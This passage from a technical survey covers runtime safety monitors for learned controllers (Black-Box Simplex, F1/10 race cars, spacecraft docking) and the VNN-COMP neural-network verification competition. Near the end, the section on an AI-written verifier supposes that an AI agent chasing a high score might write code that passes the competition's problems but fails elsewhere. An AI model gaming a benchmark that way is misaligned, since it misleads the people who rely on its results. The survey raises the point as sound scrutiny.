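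The combined test still needs a verified backup controller and an ellipsoid. Both are hard to obtain for a nonlinear plant, or when the best available backup is a neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi, Bak and colleagues, 2021; CPS means cyber-physical systems) removes both requirements. Its decision module checks individual plans while the system runs, so neither controller has to be correct.

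A plan is a finite sequence of commands, the last of which repeats forever. It is permanently safe if it keeps the plant within its limits at every future step under any disturbance the model allows. The decision module always stores one permanently safe plan. In each period, the unverified controller outputs a command, and the backup controller generates a plan that begins with it. If the module can prove the new plan permanently safe, it replaces the stored plan with the new one. If the proof fails or takes too long, it keeps the old plan. In both cases, it then carries out the first command of the stored plan.

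In the car example, suppose the wall is 3 metres away and the proposed plan is to accelerate for 0.1 seconds, brake to a stop and stay there. The car would travel 2.615 metres, so the module accepts the plan. One period later, the wall is 2.59 metres away and the car is travelling at 4.2 metres per second. If the car accelerated again before braking, it would travel 2.85 metres, so the module rejects the new plan and follows the rest of the old one. The car stops 0.385 metres from the wall.

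Mehmood and colleagues proved that the system stays safe if it starts with a permanently safe plan and the module never accepts an unsafe one. A module that rejected every plan would meet the second condition but be useless. They therefore also proved a result they call transparency: the unverified controller stays in control throughout if its commands always leave a safe plan available, the backup controller always finds one, and the module always recognises it as safe.

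Mehmood and colleagues first tested the architecture on simulated robots that start on a circle and cross to the opposite side. Both controllers plan by numerical optimisation, which the researchers cut short to make the controllers unreliable. With 12 robots, the module rejected the proposed plan ten times. All the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, just above the required minimum of 1.7.

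The published test for permanent safety has a gap. It requires that the robots keep their distance during the plan and that their straight-line paths do not cross afterwards. But two robots approaching each other on parallel lines 1 unit apart would pass closer than 1.7 units without their paths crossing. Requiring that no two robots are getting closer when the plan ends would close the gap, because at constant velocities they could not start getting closer later. The backup controller sends the robots outwards, so the problem may never have arisen in the experiments, but the safety theorem depends on the module, not on how the backup controller behaves.

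### F-16s with an unreliable backup

The other test used simulated F-16s that start on a circle and fly towards its centre at 807 feet per second. The unverified controller flies each aircraft straight to the other side. In the backup controller, each aircraft runs the ACAS Xu networks against every other aircraft. It was doubtful that the networks would work as a backup here, because their designers mainly considered two aircraft and assumed that aircraft turn immediately, while an F-16 has to roll first. In the initial safe plan, every aircraft flies in clockwise circles.

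Mehmood and colleagues compared Black-Box Simplex with direct use of the networks. They required a separation of 1,500 feet, three times the 500-foot limit for a near mid-air collision.

| Aircraft | Circle diameter | Closest distance, networks alone | Closest distance, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90,000 ft | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 70,000 ft | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | 90,000 ft | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

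With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but caused much larger detours than necessary. Black-Box Simplex let the aircraft fly closer to their intended routes. With 15 aircraft, a pattern resembling a roundabout emerged without being programmed.

Using an unverified backup requires more computation during operation. For seven robots with 28 variables in total, the module used zonotopes to allow for uncertainty, and each check on a laptop took about 1.5 milliseconds with sensor errors and 2 milliseconds with disturbances. The F-16 model needs much more computation. Mehmood and colleagues reported that their simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time per aircraft. At that rate, a single processor could simulate only about seven seconds of flight for all 15 aircraft in the two seconds between decisions, while crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. Simulating the aircraft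 in parallel could solve this. Without enough computing power, the stored plan would still keep the aircraft apart, but the module would rarely finish checking a new plan, so they would circle instead of reaching their destinations.

A stored plan also can't react to events, because it is a fixed list of commands. A conventional backup controller keeps measuring the state and correcting errors. Without those corrections, any uncertainty grows as the plan runs. If a robot's speed is uncertain by 0.1 units per second, its position becomes uncertain by another 0.3 units after three seconds. The module has to allow for this growth, so it rejects more plans. The F-16 tests simulated a model without disturbances, so they don't show how much separation the method could guarantee in wind or with imperfect sensors.

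## Race cars and spacecraft with learned controllers

In the F-16 simulations, neural networks were the backup. More often, a network is the main controller and a simpler program is ready to take over. Johnson's group tested this second arrangement on small race cars and, with the US Air Force Research Laboratory, on simulated spacecraft.

### Four controllers for one car

In 2022, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, in *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, applied the Simplex architecture to the F1/10, an open-source car one-tenth the size of a real one. They compared four learned controllers:

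- a convolutional network with 1.6 million parameters that steers from camera images;
- a small network that steers from nine lidar (laser range-finder) readings;
- a network of the same design trained by reinforcement learning;
- a linear controller, also trained by reinforcement learning, that multiplies 271 lidar readings by a matrix of weights.

The first two controllers learned to imitate a program that kept the car in the middle of the track, and the other two were trained with rewards for progress around it. All four were trained in simulation at 1 metre per second, without obstacles. They set only the steering angle, while a separate program held the speed constant. The backup was a gap-following program, which steers towards open space.

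### What the monitor checks

The monitor uses a bicycle model, which treats the car as if it had one front and one rear wheel:

ẋ = v cos θ, ẏ = v sin θ, θ̇ = v tan δ / 0.45.

Here x and y give the position, v is the speed, θ the heading and δ the steering angle, and 0.45 metres is the distance between the wheels. A fourth equation describes how the speed responds to the throttle.

Twenty times a second, the monitor computes where the car could go in the next second if the latest steering command stayed the same. It uses the box-growing algorithm from the pendulum study, with a time limit of 25 milliseconds. If the monitor can't rule out contact with a wall or obstacle, the backup takes over. The learned controller regains control only after its commands have passed the check for 1.25 seconds, which prevents rapid switching back and forth.

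The monitor checks only the effect of one command on the car, so it doesn't need to analyse the network. It can check a command from the camera network as easily as one from the linear controller.

This check holds the learned controller's command for a full second, whereas the one in the pendulum study followed the backup controller after one control period. The longer hold can make the check too cautious. At 1 metre per second, a steering angle of 20 degrees held for a second moves the car 0.38 metres sideways. On a track less than a metre wide, that could put the car against a wall, although the network would normally correct the steering much sooner.

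The check can also be too permissive, because it doesn't show that the backup could avoid a collision afterwards. In the bicycle model, the car's path depends only on the steering angle, so a backup that braked without changing the steering would stay on the path that the monitor had just checked. The gap-following program instead steers onto a different, unchecked path. Musau and colleagues acknowledge that the car could enter a state from which every path leads to a collision.

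### Results in simulation and on the real car

The simulations consisted of 1,440 runs of up to a minute each, at three speeds. In the runs with obstacles, six traffic cones stood at random places on the track, and the monitor had their positions in advance.

With the monitor on, 93 runs (6.5%) ended in a collision. Of these, 53 involved the two imitation-trained controllers at 1.5 metres per second. They collided in about 22% of their 240 runs at that speed, compared with 3% of all other runs. A longer horizon eliminated these collisions in later runs. Musau and colleagues attribute the need for a longer horizon to the simulator's friction, which differed from the real car's.

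The paper reports a 93.5% success rate in preventing unsafe behaviour. But it doesn't report how often the same controllers crashed without the monitor, so the figure doesn't show how many collisions the monitor prevented.

The real car made 80 one-minute runs at 0.5 and 1 metre per second, without cones, and none ended in a collision. The table shows the share of time the backup drove, averaged over the runs in each setting. The hardware column is for the 25-millisecond budget.

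| Learned controller | Simulation, no cones, 1 m/s | Simulation, cones, 1 m/s | Simulation, cones, 1.5 m/s | Real car, no cones, 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network | 21% | 46% | 62% | 90% |
| Lidar network, imitation | 5% | 39% | 67% | 86% |
| Lidar network, reinforcement | 89% | 87% | 91% | 90% |
| Linear controller | 50% | 54% | 74% | 76% |

Across the hardware settings, the backup drove 74% to 91% of the time, so the absence of collisions is better evidence for the gap-following program than for safe use of the learned controllers. The real track was also much narrower than the simulated one, which was at least 2 metres wide, so the results don't show how much of the increase came from moving the controllers to real hardware.

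### What the monitor has to trust

The guarantee for the computed set depends on the car model. Musau and colleagues fitted the model to recorded drives, and it closely matched further test drives, but they did not add a margin for its remaining errors. The monitor also needs accurate measurements of the car's position and speed, and a correct map of the walls and cones.

The method also assumes that checks finish on time, but the car's computer ran ordinary Linux, which doesn't guarantee this. With the 25-millisecond budget, at most 0.07% of checks were late on average, or about one per one-minute run. The learned controllers ran on a separate computer because the camera network needed too much of the car's processing power, so the test shows that the monitor can run on a small computer, but not that the whole system can.

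The most serious gap is that the backup has no guarantee. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) suggests one way to address this. Its method trains a network to estimate which states are safe for a seven-variable model of this type of car. A monitor could use these estimates to keep the car out of states from which it cannot recover, but the monitor would then rely on another network.

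### A precedent in service

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a runtime-assurance system saved a student pilot in an F-16 in May 2016. The pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the Air Force had begun installing in 2014, then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

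This is strong evidence that automatic switching can work outside the laboratory. The main controller was a human, but the same principle applies to a neural network, because the system has to predict the aircraft's path, not the pilot's intentions. However, a neural network might trigger the backup much more often than a trained pilot does, as the race car's controllers did.

Hobbs and colleagues also list applications to road vehicles, walking robots, air traffic control and spacecraft. They say that runtime assurance should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

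### Switching and filtering

The race-car monitor either accepts a command or hands control to the backup. A filter instead changes the command by the smallest amount that keeps the system safe.

Hobbs and colleagues use the example of a spacecraft moving in a straight line towards an object, with its acceleration limited to 1 in either direction. At distance d and approach speed v, it can still stop if

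h = 2d − v² ≥ 0.

If a is the acceleration towards the object, h changes at the rate −2v(1 + a). One common rule for a filter is that h may not fall faster than at the rate h. It can then shrink towards zero but never reach it. The rule limits the acceleration to

a ≤ h/(2v) − 1.

Suppose the spacecraft is moving at speed 1 and the main controller requests full acceleration towards the object. The table compares this filter with a switching monitor that acts every 0.1 units of time and uses full braking as its backup.

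| Distance | Acceleration with switching | Acceleration with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.65 | −1 | −0.85 |

The filter intervenes earlier and more gently than the switching monitor, which acts only at the last safe moment. A different rule could make the filter intervene later. In either design, engineers can compute the safe set in advance, as with the pendulum's ellipsoid, or the monitor can look ahead by simulating the backup.

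### Training with the monitor on

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, so it is usually too dangerous to do on a real vehicle. A monitor could make it safer by blocking dangerous commands during training, but the controller may then never learn to avoid them itself.

*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 880 controllers, ten for each combination of task, monitor and training method. The simulated tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The team included Johnson and Kerianne Hobbs of the Air Force Research Laboratory.

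In the docking task, a spacecraft starts at rest 100 to 150 metres from another. It succeeds if it comes within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 metres per second. The monitor enforces a speed limit that falls with the distance d:

v ≤ 0.2 + 2nd,

where n, the rate at which the target circles the Earth, is 0.001027 radians per second. This allows 0.41 metres per second at a distance of 100 metres.

The factor 2n can be interpreted using elliptical paths, described by Hobbs and colleagues, on which one spacecraft can circle another without using its engines. Its speed on these paths never exceeds 2n times the distance d between the two, so a spacecraft that is coasting safely also stays within the limit. But at 20 metres the limit is still 0.24 metres per second, so a spacecraft can stay within the limit and still arrive too fast to dock.

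Hamilton and colleagues trained some controllers with a monitor, with or without a small penalty each time it intervened. They trained others without a monitor and penalized them for breaking a limit. They tested each trained controller 100 times with the monitor on and 100 times with it off. The table shows results for two-dimensional docking with PPO, one of the two learning algorithms they used. The last column gives the average number of violations divided by the average length of a run.

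| Monitor during training | Penalty | Docked, monitor on | Docked, monitor off | Steps in violation, monitor off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching, safe set in advance | No | 85% | 83% | 67% |
| Switching, safe set in advance | Yes | 88% | 89% | 0.2% |
| Switching, look-ahead | No | 92% | 34% | 84% |
| Switching, look-ahead | Yes | 73% | 46% | 36% |
| Filter, safe set in advance | No | 96% | 23% | 92% |
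| Filter, safe set in advance | Yes | 93% | 80% | 39% |
| Filter, look-ahead | No | 96% | 19% | 93% |
| Filter, look-ahead | Yes | 95% | 77% | 43% |
| None | For violations | 67–91% | 68–93% | 0.1–0.2% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that controllers sometimes become dependent on the monitor. They tested for this mainly by checking whether reward or docking success dropped when they turned the monitor off. The violations suggest that dependence was more common than this test shows. The controllers in the first row docked almost as often without the monitor but broke a limit in two-thirds of their steps.

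The penalty may have been too small to prevent dependence. Each intervention deducted 0.001 points, while docking earned 1 point, so a controller lost only a tenth of the docking reward after 100 interventions. The controllers that trained without a monitor lost at least 0.1 points for each step above the speed limit, so part of their better behaviour may come from the larger penalty. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of penalty size for future work.

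They found that switching with a safe set computed in advance was the best type of monitor for training. They suggest that it lets the controller explore more because it intervenes only at the last moment. The intervention counts fit this explanation. When they tested controllers trained with the penalty but no monitor, this switching intervened about once per run, while the corresponding filter intervened 135 times.

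Small differences in docking success are less reliable. The last row combines four groups of controllers trained without any monitor, and their success with the monitor off ranged from 68% to 93%. The conclusion about switching also doesn't hold for every task. PPO controllers trained with a monitor kept the pendulum upright in every test without the monitor, except those whose training data replaced their own commands with the monitor's. The docking results are also weak evidence about SAC, the other learning algorithm, because its controllers almost never docked in any arrangement and the designers had chosen the rewards with PPO in mind.

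A monitor can also prevent a controller from completing its task. In three-dimensional docking, one group of controllers trained without a monitor docked in 80% of tests. When the look-ahead filter was turned on, it intervened at every step and the success rate fell to 3%.

The controller's dependence on the monitor matters less if engineers plan to keep the monitor on permanently. That dependence still removes a layer of protection, because the controller will probably behave dangerously whenever the monitor fails.

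### Later work

*Learning When to Act* (2026) reports a clearer benefit from training with a monitor. Its controllers choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one, and longer waits reduce communication. Removing the monitor and its penalty shortened the average wait from 0.39 to 0.27 seconds for a pendulum, from 0.31 to 0.17 for a cart and pole, and from 0.28 to 0.22 for a quadrotor. Because both were removed together, the benefit can't be attributed to either one alone. Hamilton and colleagues had found that well-designed rewards generally mattered more than safe exploration.

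Hobbs's team has moved from docking to inspection, in which one spacecraft flies around another. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) uses drones in place of spacecraft. *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance* (2024) examines how long such controllers take to run on space hardware. The team presented both papers at an aerospace conference in 2025.

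### Monitoring compared with proof in advance

| | Runtime assurance | Closed-loop proof in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Needs from the network | Its current command | Its full structure and weights |
| States covered | Those the system actually visits | Every state in a chosen starting set |
| Plant model must be accurate for | The look-ahead period and the backup's manoeuvre | The whole period of the proof |
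| Also needs | A safe backup, working sensors and enough computing time | A model of what the sensors report |
| When a check is inconclusive | The backup takes over, perhaps unnecessarily | Engineers have no guarantee |

For the camera network, the main advantage of monitoring is that it doesn't need a model that predicts the camera image from every possible position of the car. A closed-loop proof would need one, and Musau and colleagues knew of no clear way to build it. The monitor can do without it because the network has already turned the real image into a command. Verification methods also still can't handle the very large networks in many real applications, according to Sasaki and colleagues. No program settled ARCH-COMP's own spacecraft-docking problem in 2025.

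A monitor also starts from a new measurement in every control period, so model errors have less time to build up than in a proof made in advance. Such a proof does not apply if the vehicle starts outside the chosen set or if ice makes the road more slippery than the model assumes, and the vehicle may not detect either problem. A monitor can also fail on ice if its model overestimates how well the vehicle can brake.

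Proof has an advantage over monitoring when the system also has to complete a task. One of the ARCH-COMP problems that Sasaki and colleagues describe requires a vehicle to reach a small target region within ten seconds. A monitor that enforces only safety limits would allow the vehicle to stop before reaching it. Proof can also reveal a fault before anyone uses the system, while a monitor may detect it only when the backup has to act.

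Neither approach can rely on testing alone for very rare failures. Hobbs and colleagues cite a commercial aviation standard that allows the most serious failures less than once per billion flight hours. The 1,440 simulated race-car runs total at most 24 hours of driving.

Engineers can also combine the two approaches by proving in advance that the backup is safe and relying on the monitor to check the network. A backup can be much simpler than a camera network, which makes this proof more feasible. Musau and colleagues planned to develop a verified backup and switching rule for the race car next.

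## The competition VNN-COMP

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) compares programs each year by running them on the same open-loop problems, on machines of equal cost. Its results are the most direct evidence of how star sets compare with other methods. Johnson and Bak are its general chairs, and both enter programs.

### From a workshop to a yearly contest

According to VNN-COMP's website, the competition grew out of a workshop at a 2019 spring symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The first contest followed in 2020. Hybrid systems researchers already had a friendly competition, ARCH-COMP. VNN-COMP likewise gives every team the same problems, but it also ranks the programs.

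Twelve teams took part in 2021, and the organisers ran all the programs on rented Amazon machines, as Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021) report in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) reports that the numbers of teams and benchmarks grew, some of them from industry, and acknowledges support from DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme. Eight teams submitted programs in 2025 and eleven in 2026.

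| Year | Host event | Authors of the official report |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Workshop on formal methods for autonomous systems (FoMLAS) | Bak, Liu, Johnson |
| 2022 | FoMLAS | Müller, Brix, Bak, Liu, Johnson |
| 2023 | FoMLAS | Brix, Bak, Liu, Johnson |
| 2024 | Symposium on AI Verification (SAIV) | Brix, Bak, Johnson, Wu |
| 2025 | SAIV | Kaulen, Ladner, Bak, Johnson and seven others |
| 2026 | SAIV | Ladner, Kaulen, Bak, Johnson and five others |

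Johnson helped found the competition, and he and Bak are the only people who co-wrote all six reports. This long involvement is probably why they are its general chairs.

### Organisers who compete

Four of the 13 programs in 2026 came from the general chairs' groups: NNV and n2v from Vanderbilt, and nnenum and Vibecheck from Stony Brook. Several arrangements limit this conflict of interest. Four other researchers serve as evaluation chairs. The organisers publish the result files and scoring scripts, so anyone can recompute the ranking. In 2026 they also released the software that runs the evaluation. Participants vote on which benchmarks belong in the main ("regular") track.

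However, the evaluation chairs have ties to competing tools. Tobias Ladner and Lukas Koller entered CORA in 2026, Konstantin Kaulen entered a program called SuperSimple, and Christopher Brix co-wrote a method that the winner, α,β-CROWN, uses. The main safeguard is therefore that competitors can check one another's work.

Participants also propose many of the benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 in the 2026 regular track, and Bak proposed or co-proposed three. Proposing benchmarks does not seem to explain the ranking. α,β-CROWN got the maximum score on every benchmark that other teams proposed, and lost points only on three that its own team proposed. On two of Bak's benchmarks, nnenum settled one instance out of 21 and none out of 18.

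### File formats and scoring

Each problem, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The network comes as an ONNX file, a common format that stores a network's operations and weights regardless of the software used for training. The property comes in VNN-LIB, a text format that describes a counterexample. For the small network from the ACAS Xu case, the property that y stays below 2.5 looks like this:

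```
(assert (>= X_0 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (>= X_1 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_1 1.0))
(assert (>= Y_0 2.5))
```

A program answers "sat" if it finds an input that satisfies all these lines, and "unsat" if no such input exists, which means that the property holds. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), which Johnson co-wrote, credits the competition with developing common standards for the field and reports that more than a dozen verifiers exist.

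The first version of VNN-LIB could express only simple conditions, so benchmark designers had to build more complex ones into the network. In a benchmark about power grids, for example, part of the network computes sines and cosines to check whether the other part's prediction satisfies the laws of the grid. VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, allows nonlinear conditions and properties that involve several networks.

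Ladner and colleagues describe the 2026 scoring rules, under which a correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing. An uncertain answer is therefore worth giving only if it has more than a 93.75% chance of being right. Speed matters only for meeting the time limit, since in 2025 the organisers dropped a bonus for fast answers.

The organisers then scale the points so that the best program on each benchmark gets 100, and a negative total counts as 0. This gives every benchmark equal weight, whatever its size. An instance in a control systems benchmark with 12 instances is therefore worth about 90 times as much as one in safeNLP, a sentence classification benchmark with 1,080.

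Teams choose between machines of equal cost. nnenum ran on one with 64 virtual processors and no graphics card, while most other programs ran on one with 32 virtual processors and a graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

### NNV and nnenum in the rankings

In 2020, nnenum was the only program to verify all the ACAS Xu benchmarks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* ranks it sixth of seven, one place behind NNV, though an alternative scoring scheme would have reversed their order. In 2026, NNV came fifth again and nnenum came eleventh in a larger field.

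The table shows the 2026 regular track, which had 3,373 instances. A penalty means either a wrong answer or a missing or invalid counterexample.

| Place | Program | Score | Properties reported safe | Violations found | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
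| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

NNV also came fourth in the smaller extended track and n2v fifth. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck again took the first two places.

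nnenum's low place partly reflects its narrow scope. It did not enter about half of the regular benchmarks, many of which use activation functions or network designs that it can't handle. The next table compares the number of instances settled on eight benchmarks that nnenum did enter.

| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN | NNV | n2v | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 186 | 177 | 118 | 183 |
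| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 60 | 60 | 60 | 54 | 60 |
| Indoor images under camera motion | 100 | 99 | 96 | 96 | 52 |
| Small image classifiers (CORA team) | 180 | 152 | 104 | 145 | 22 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 32 | 32 | 20 | 12 | 14 |
| Database and video-streaming networks | 194 | 194 | 31 | 37 | 22 |
| Encoded logic puzzles | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 31 |

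Star sets still do well on the first three benchmarks. On the small image classifiers, nnenum proved 21 properties, compared with 25 for α,β-CROWN, but found only one of the 127 violations. NNV proved none and found 104 violations. A quick search for counterexamples can therefore matter as much to a program's score as its method of proof.

### Branch and bound on a graphics card

α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, does not compute a reachable set. It starts from the output that the property concerns and works backwards, replacing each neuron with a linear bound until only the inputs remain. For y = h₁ + h₂ in the small network, this gives the same upper limit as the approximate star, 3, with a few multiplications and no linear program. The method is called CROWN and closely resembles DeepPoly's.

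The α in the program's name refers to an adjustable slope, not to the predicate variables of a star set. For an unstable neuron with input x, any line sx with s between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound on the output. Suppose the property concerns h₁ − h₂. Combining this lower bound on h₂ with the triangle's upper bound on h₁ gives

h₁ − h₂ ≤ (a₁ + a₂ + 2)/2 − s(a₁ − a₂).

The right-hand side can be as large as 3 with s = 1, but is at most 2, the true maximum, with s = 0. α,β-CROWN improves the slopes by gradient ascent, in small steps like those used to train a network. Every permitted slope gives a valid bound, so the program can stop as soon as the bound is good enough.

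If the bounds still don't prove the property, the program divides the problem by splitting either an unstable neuron, as nnenum does, or the range of an input. It then bounds each part and divides again where necessary. This procedure is called branch and bound.

The β refers to multipliers that account for the splits. Where both neurons are active, y = 2a₁, and the inputs satisfy a₁ + a₂ ≥ 0 and a₁ − a₂ ≥ 0. The input ranges alone show only that y is at least −2. But subtracting nonnegative multiples of these two quantities can only lower the result, so

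y ≥ 2a₁ − β₁(a₁ + a₂) − β₂(a₁ − a₂)

for any β₁ and β₂ that are at least 0. With both equal to 1, the right-hand side is 0, so y ≥ 0. nnenum would need a linear program to find this bound.

These calculations consist mostly of matrix multiplications that are the same for every part of the problem, so a graphics card can process many parts at once. nnenum and NNV solve their linear programs on ordinary processors. This hardly matters on easy instances. nnenum proved the first ACAS Xu instance in 0.99 seconds, while α,β-CROWN took 2.37 seconds. On a harder instance, nnenum took 61.5 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 2.26 seconds.

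Bound propagation also suits the competition because it checks only the given property. A star-set analysis describes all the outputs, which is useful for checking more properties or finding every counterexample, but the competition awards no points for either. α,β-CROWN also handles many more kinds of layers, including the attention layers that NNV3 can't analyse.

The main limit is the graphics card's memory. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) divided the matrices between two cards, which roughly halved the peak memory needed on each.

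MATLAB users also have a new alternative to NNV. MATLAB has offered an interface to α,β-CROWN since the first release of 2026, according to MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*. MathWorks was one of two companies that paid for VNN-COMP's computing that year.

### Two successors

n2v is the Vanderbilt group's Python successor to NNV. It works directly with PyTorch, the library that many researchers use to train networks, and needs no MATLAB licence. It offers star sets, zonotopes, boxes and conformal verification, and solves its linear programs with the free solver HiGHS.

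In its first year, n2v found more violations than NNV but reported far fewer properties as safe (632 compared with 1,028). On ACAS Xu, it proved 80 properties, while NNV proved 130. n2v did better than NNV on some benchmarks, including a nonlinear cruise-control problem in the extended track, where it settled 39 of 50 instances and NNV settled 19. n2v is easier to adopt than NNV but can't yet fully replace it.

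Bak and Doug Wehbe, who also works on nnenum, built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They describe it as "vibe-coded", a term for software written mainly by telling an AI system what you want. It combines bound propagation, adjustable slopes, zonotopes, star sets and an exact optimisation method with what they call a "maybe new" branch-and-bound solver for graphics cards.

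Vibecheck settled 3,108 instances, only 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, which a large team had developed over several years. Most of Vibecheck's methods were already public, so the result is better evidence that AI can quickly build a strong program from known methods than that it can invent a better one. nnenum's developers came second with this different design, which suggests that nnenum's position is due more to its method and limited scope than to their skill.

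### Trusting a verifier that AI wrote

The organisers checked each of the 1,161 violations that Vibecheck found by running the counterexample through the network, so nobody has to trust Vibecheck's code for those results. Accepting a "safe" answer does require trusting the code, because the answer comes with nothing comparable to check.

The competition provides some evidence about these answers. Other programs found valid counterexamples for more than a thousand instances, and Vibecheck reported none of them as safe. It proved no more properties than α,β-CROWN on any regular benchmark, so the two programs probably proved mostly the same properties. But they use similar methods and could share a mistake.

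Two benchmarks test for false proofs more directly. One encodes 100 logic puzzles with known answers, using a construction like the one Katz and colleagues used to argue that verification is NP-complete. Half of the puzzles have solutions, so half of the properties are false. Vibecheck got all 100 right.

The other, SoundnessBench, has 60 instances, some with counterexamples that its designers hid from the usual attacks. A program that treats a failed attack as a sign of safety is likely to report some of these instances as safe when they are not.

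| Program | Reported safe | Violations found | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |

Vibecheck left the remaining seven instances unanswered. α,β-CROWN settled six more instances than Vibecheck but scored lower because of one penalty. NNV and nnenum have no results on this benchmark, so the benchmark provides no evidence about their soundness.

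Vibecheck's record is therefore as good as that of any program in the competition. The penalties for other programs also show that code written by people can be wrong. However, an AI agent aiming for a high score might write code that does well on the competition's problems but fails elsewhere, and people may not have read all of it closely enough to notice. The code is public, so anyone can review it independently.

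A proof that a separate program can check is a stronger basis for trust. Suppose both neurons in the small network are active, so that y = 2a₁, and an output of 2.5 or more is unsafe. A counterexample would need a₁ ≤ 1 and 2a₁ ≥ 2.5. Doubling the first inequality gives 2a₁ ≤ 2, which contradicts the second. The multipliers, 2 for the first inequality and 1 for the second, are a complete certificate for this part of the problem. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a list of linear inequalities has no solution.

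A full proof needs a certificate for every part and evidence that the parts cover all the inputs. The checker only has to multiply and add, which it can do with exact fractions, so it can be much simpler than the verifier. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues used the theorem prover Imandra to build an independent checker for Marabou's proofs. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs for "safe" answers as a long-term goal for the competition. With such a rule, it would matter much less whether a person or an AI system wrote the verifier.

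### Rounding errors and the stricter check

Computers store most numbers only approximately, which makes even counterexamples hard to judge. Before 2026, the organisers accepted a counterexample if it met the stated conditions within a small tolerance. Suppose a network outputs its input unchanged, the input can be at most 1, and outputs of 1.00005 or more are unsafe. The network is safe, but with a tolerance of 0.0001 the input 1.00005 would count as a counterexample. One program could then prove the property while another reported a violation, and the rules could treat both answers as correct.

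Since 2026, the input has had to meet its conditions exactly. The organisers compute the output with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and distinguish three outcomes:

- If the output is unsafe, the counterexample earns full points and proves any "safe" answer wrong.
- If the output misses the unsafe set by no more than 0.0001, the counterexample still earns full points but does not count against a "safe" answer.
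- Otherwise the program gets a penalty.

In the example, the input 1 now falls into the middle group. Two contradictory answers can therefore still both earn points, but a program with a correct proof no longer risks a penalty.

Proofs have a similar weakness. Most verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but networks run in floating-point arithmetic, where the order of additions can change the result. In single precision, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0 instead of 1. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may therefore not hold for the network as it runs, and the verifier's own calculations can also contain rounding errors. NNV and nnenum do not account for rounding, though PyRAT's developers say that PyRAT does when it runs on a CPU.

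*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues that existing network verifiers cannot rule out faults in a network's software. It presents 912 test problems written in C, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters, and evaluates eight general-purpose software verifiers on them. Rounding matters most when the output can come very close to the unsafe set, and is unlikely to change the answer for a property that holds with a wide margin.

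### nnenum's 58 penalties

Of nnenum's 58 penalties, 54 came from safeNLP, two from a malware classifier, one from ACAS Xu and one from the control benchmark. Ladner and colleagues do not give a cause. In at least 11 cases, including the one from ACAS Xu, another program found a valid counterexample, so the property was false. In those cases nnenum must have either reported a false property as safe, which would be a serious fault, or correctly reported a violation but failed to give a valid counterexample.

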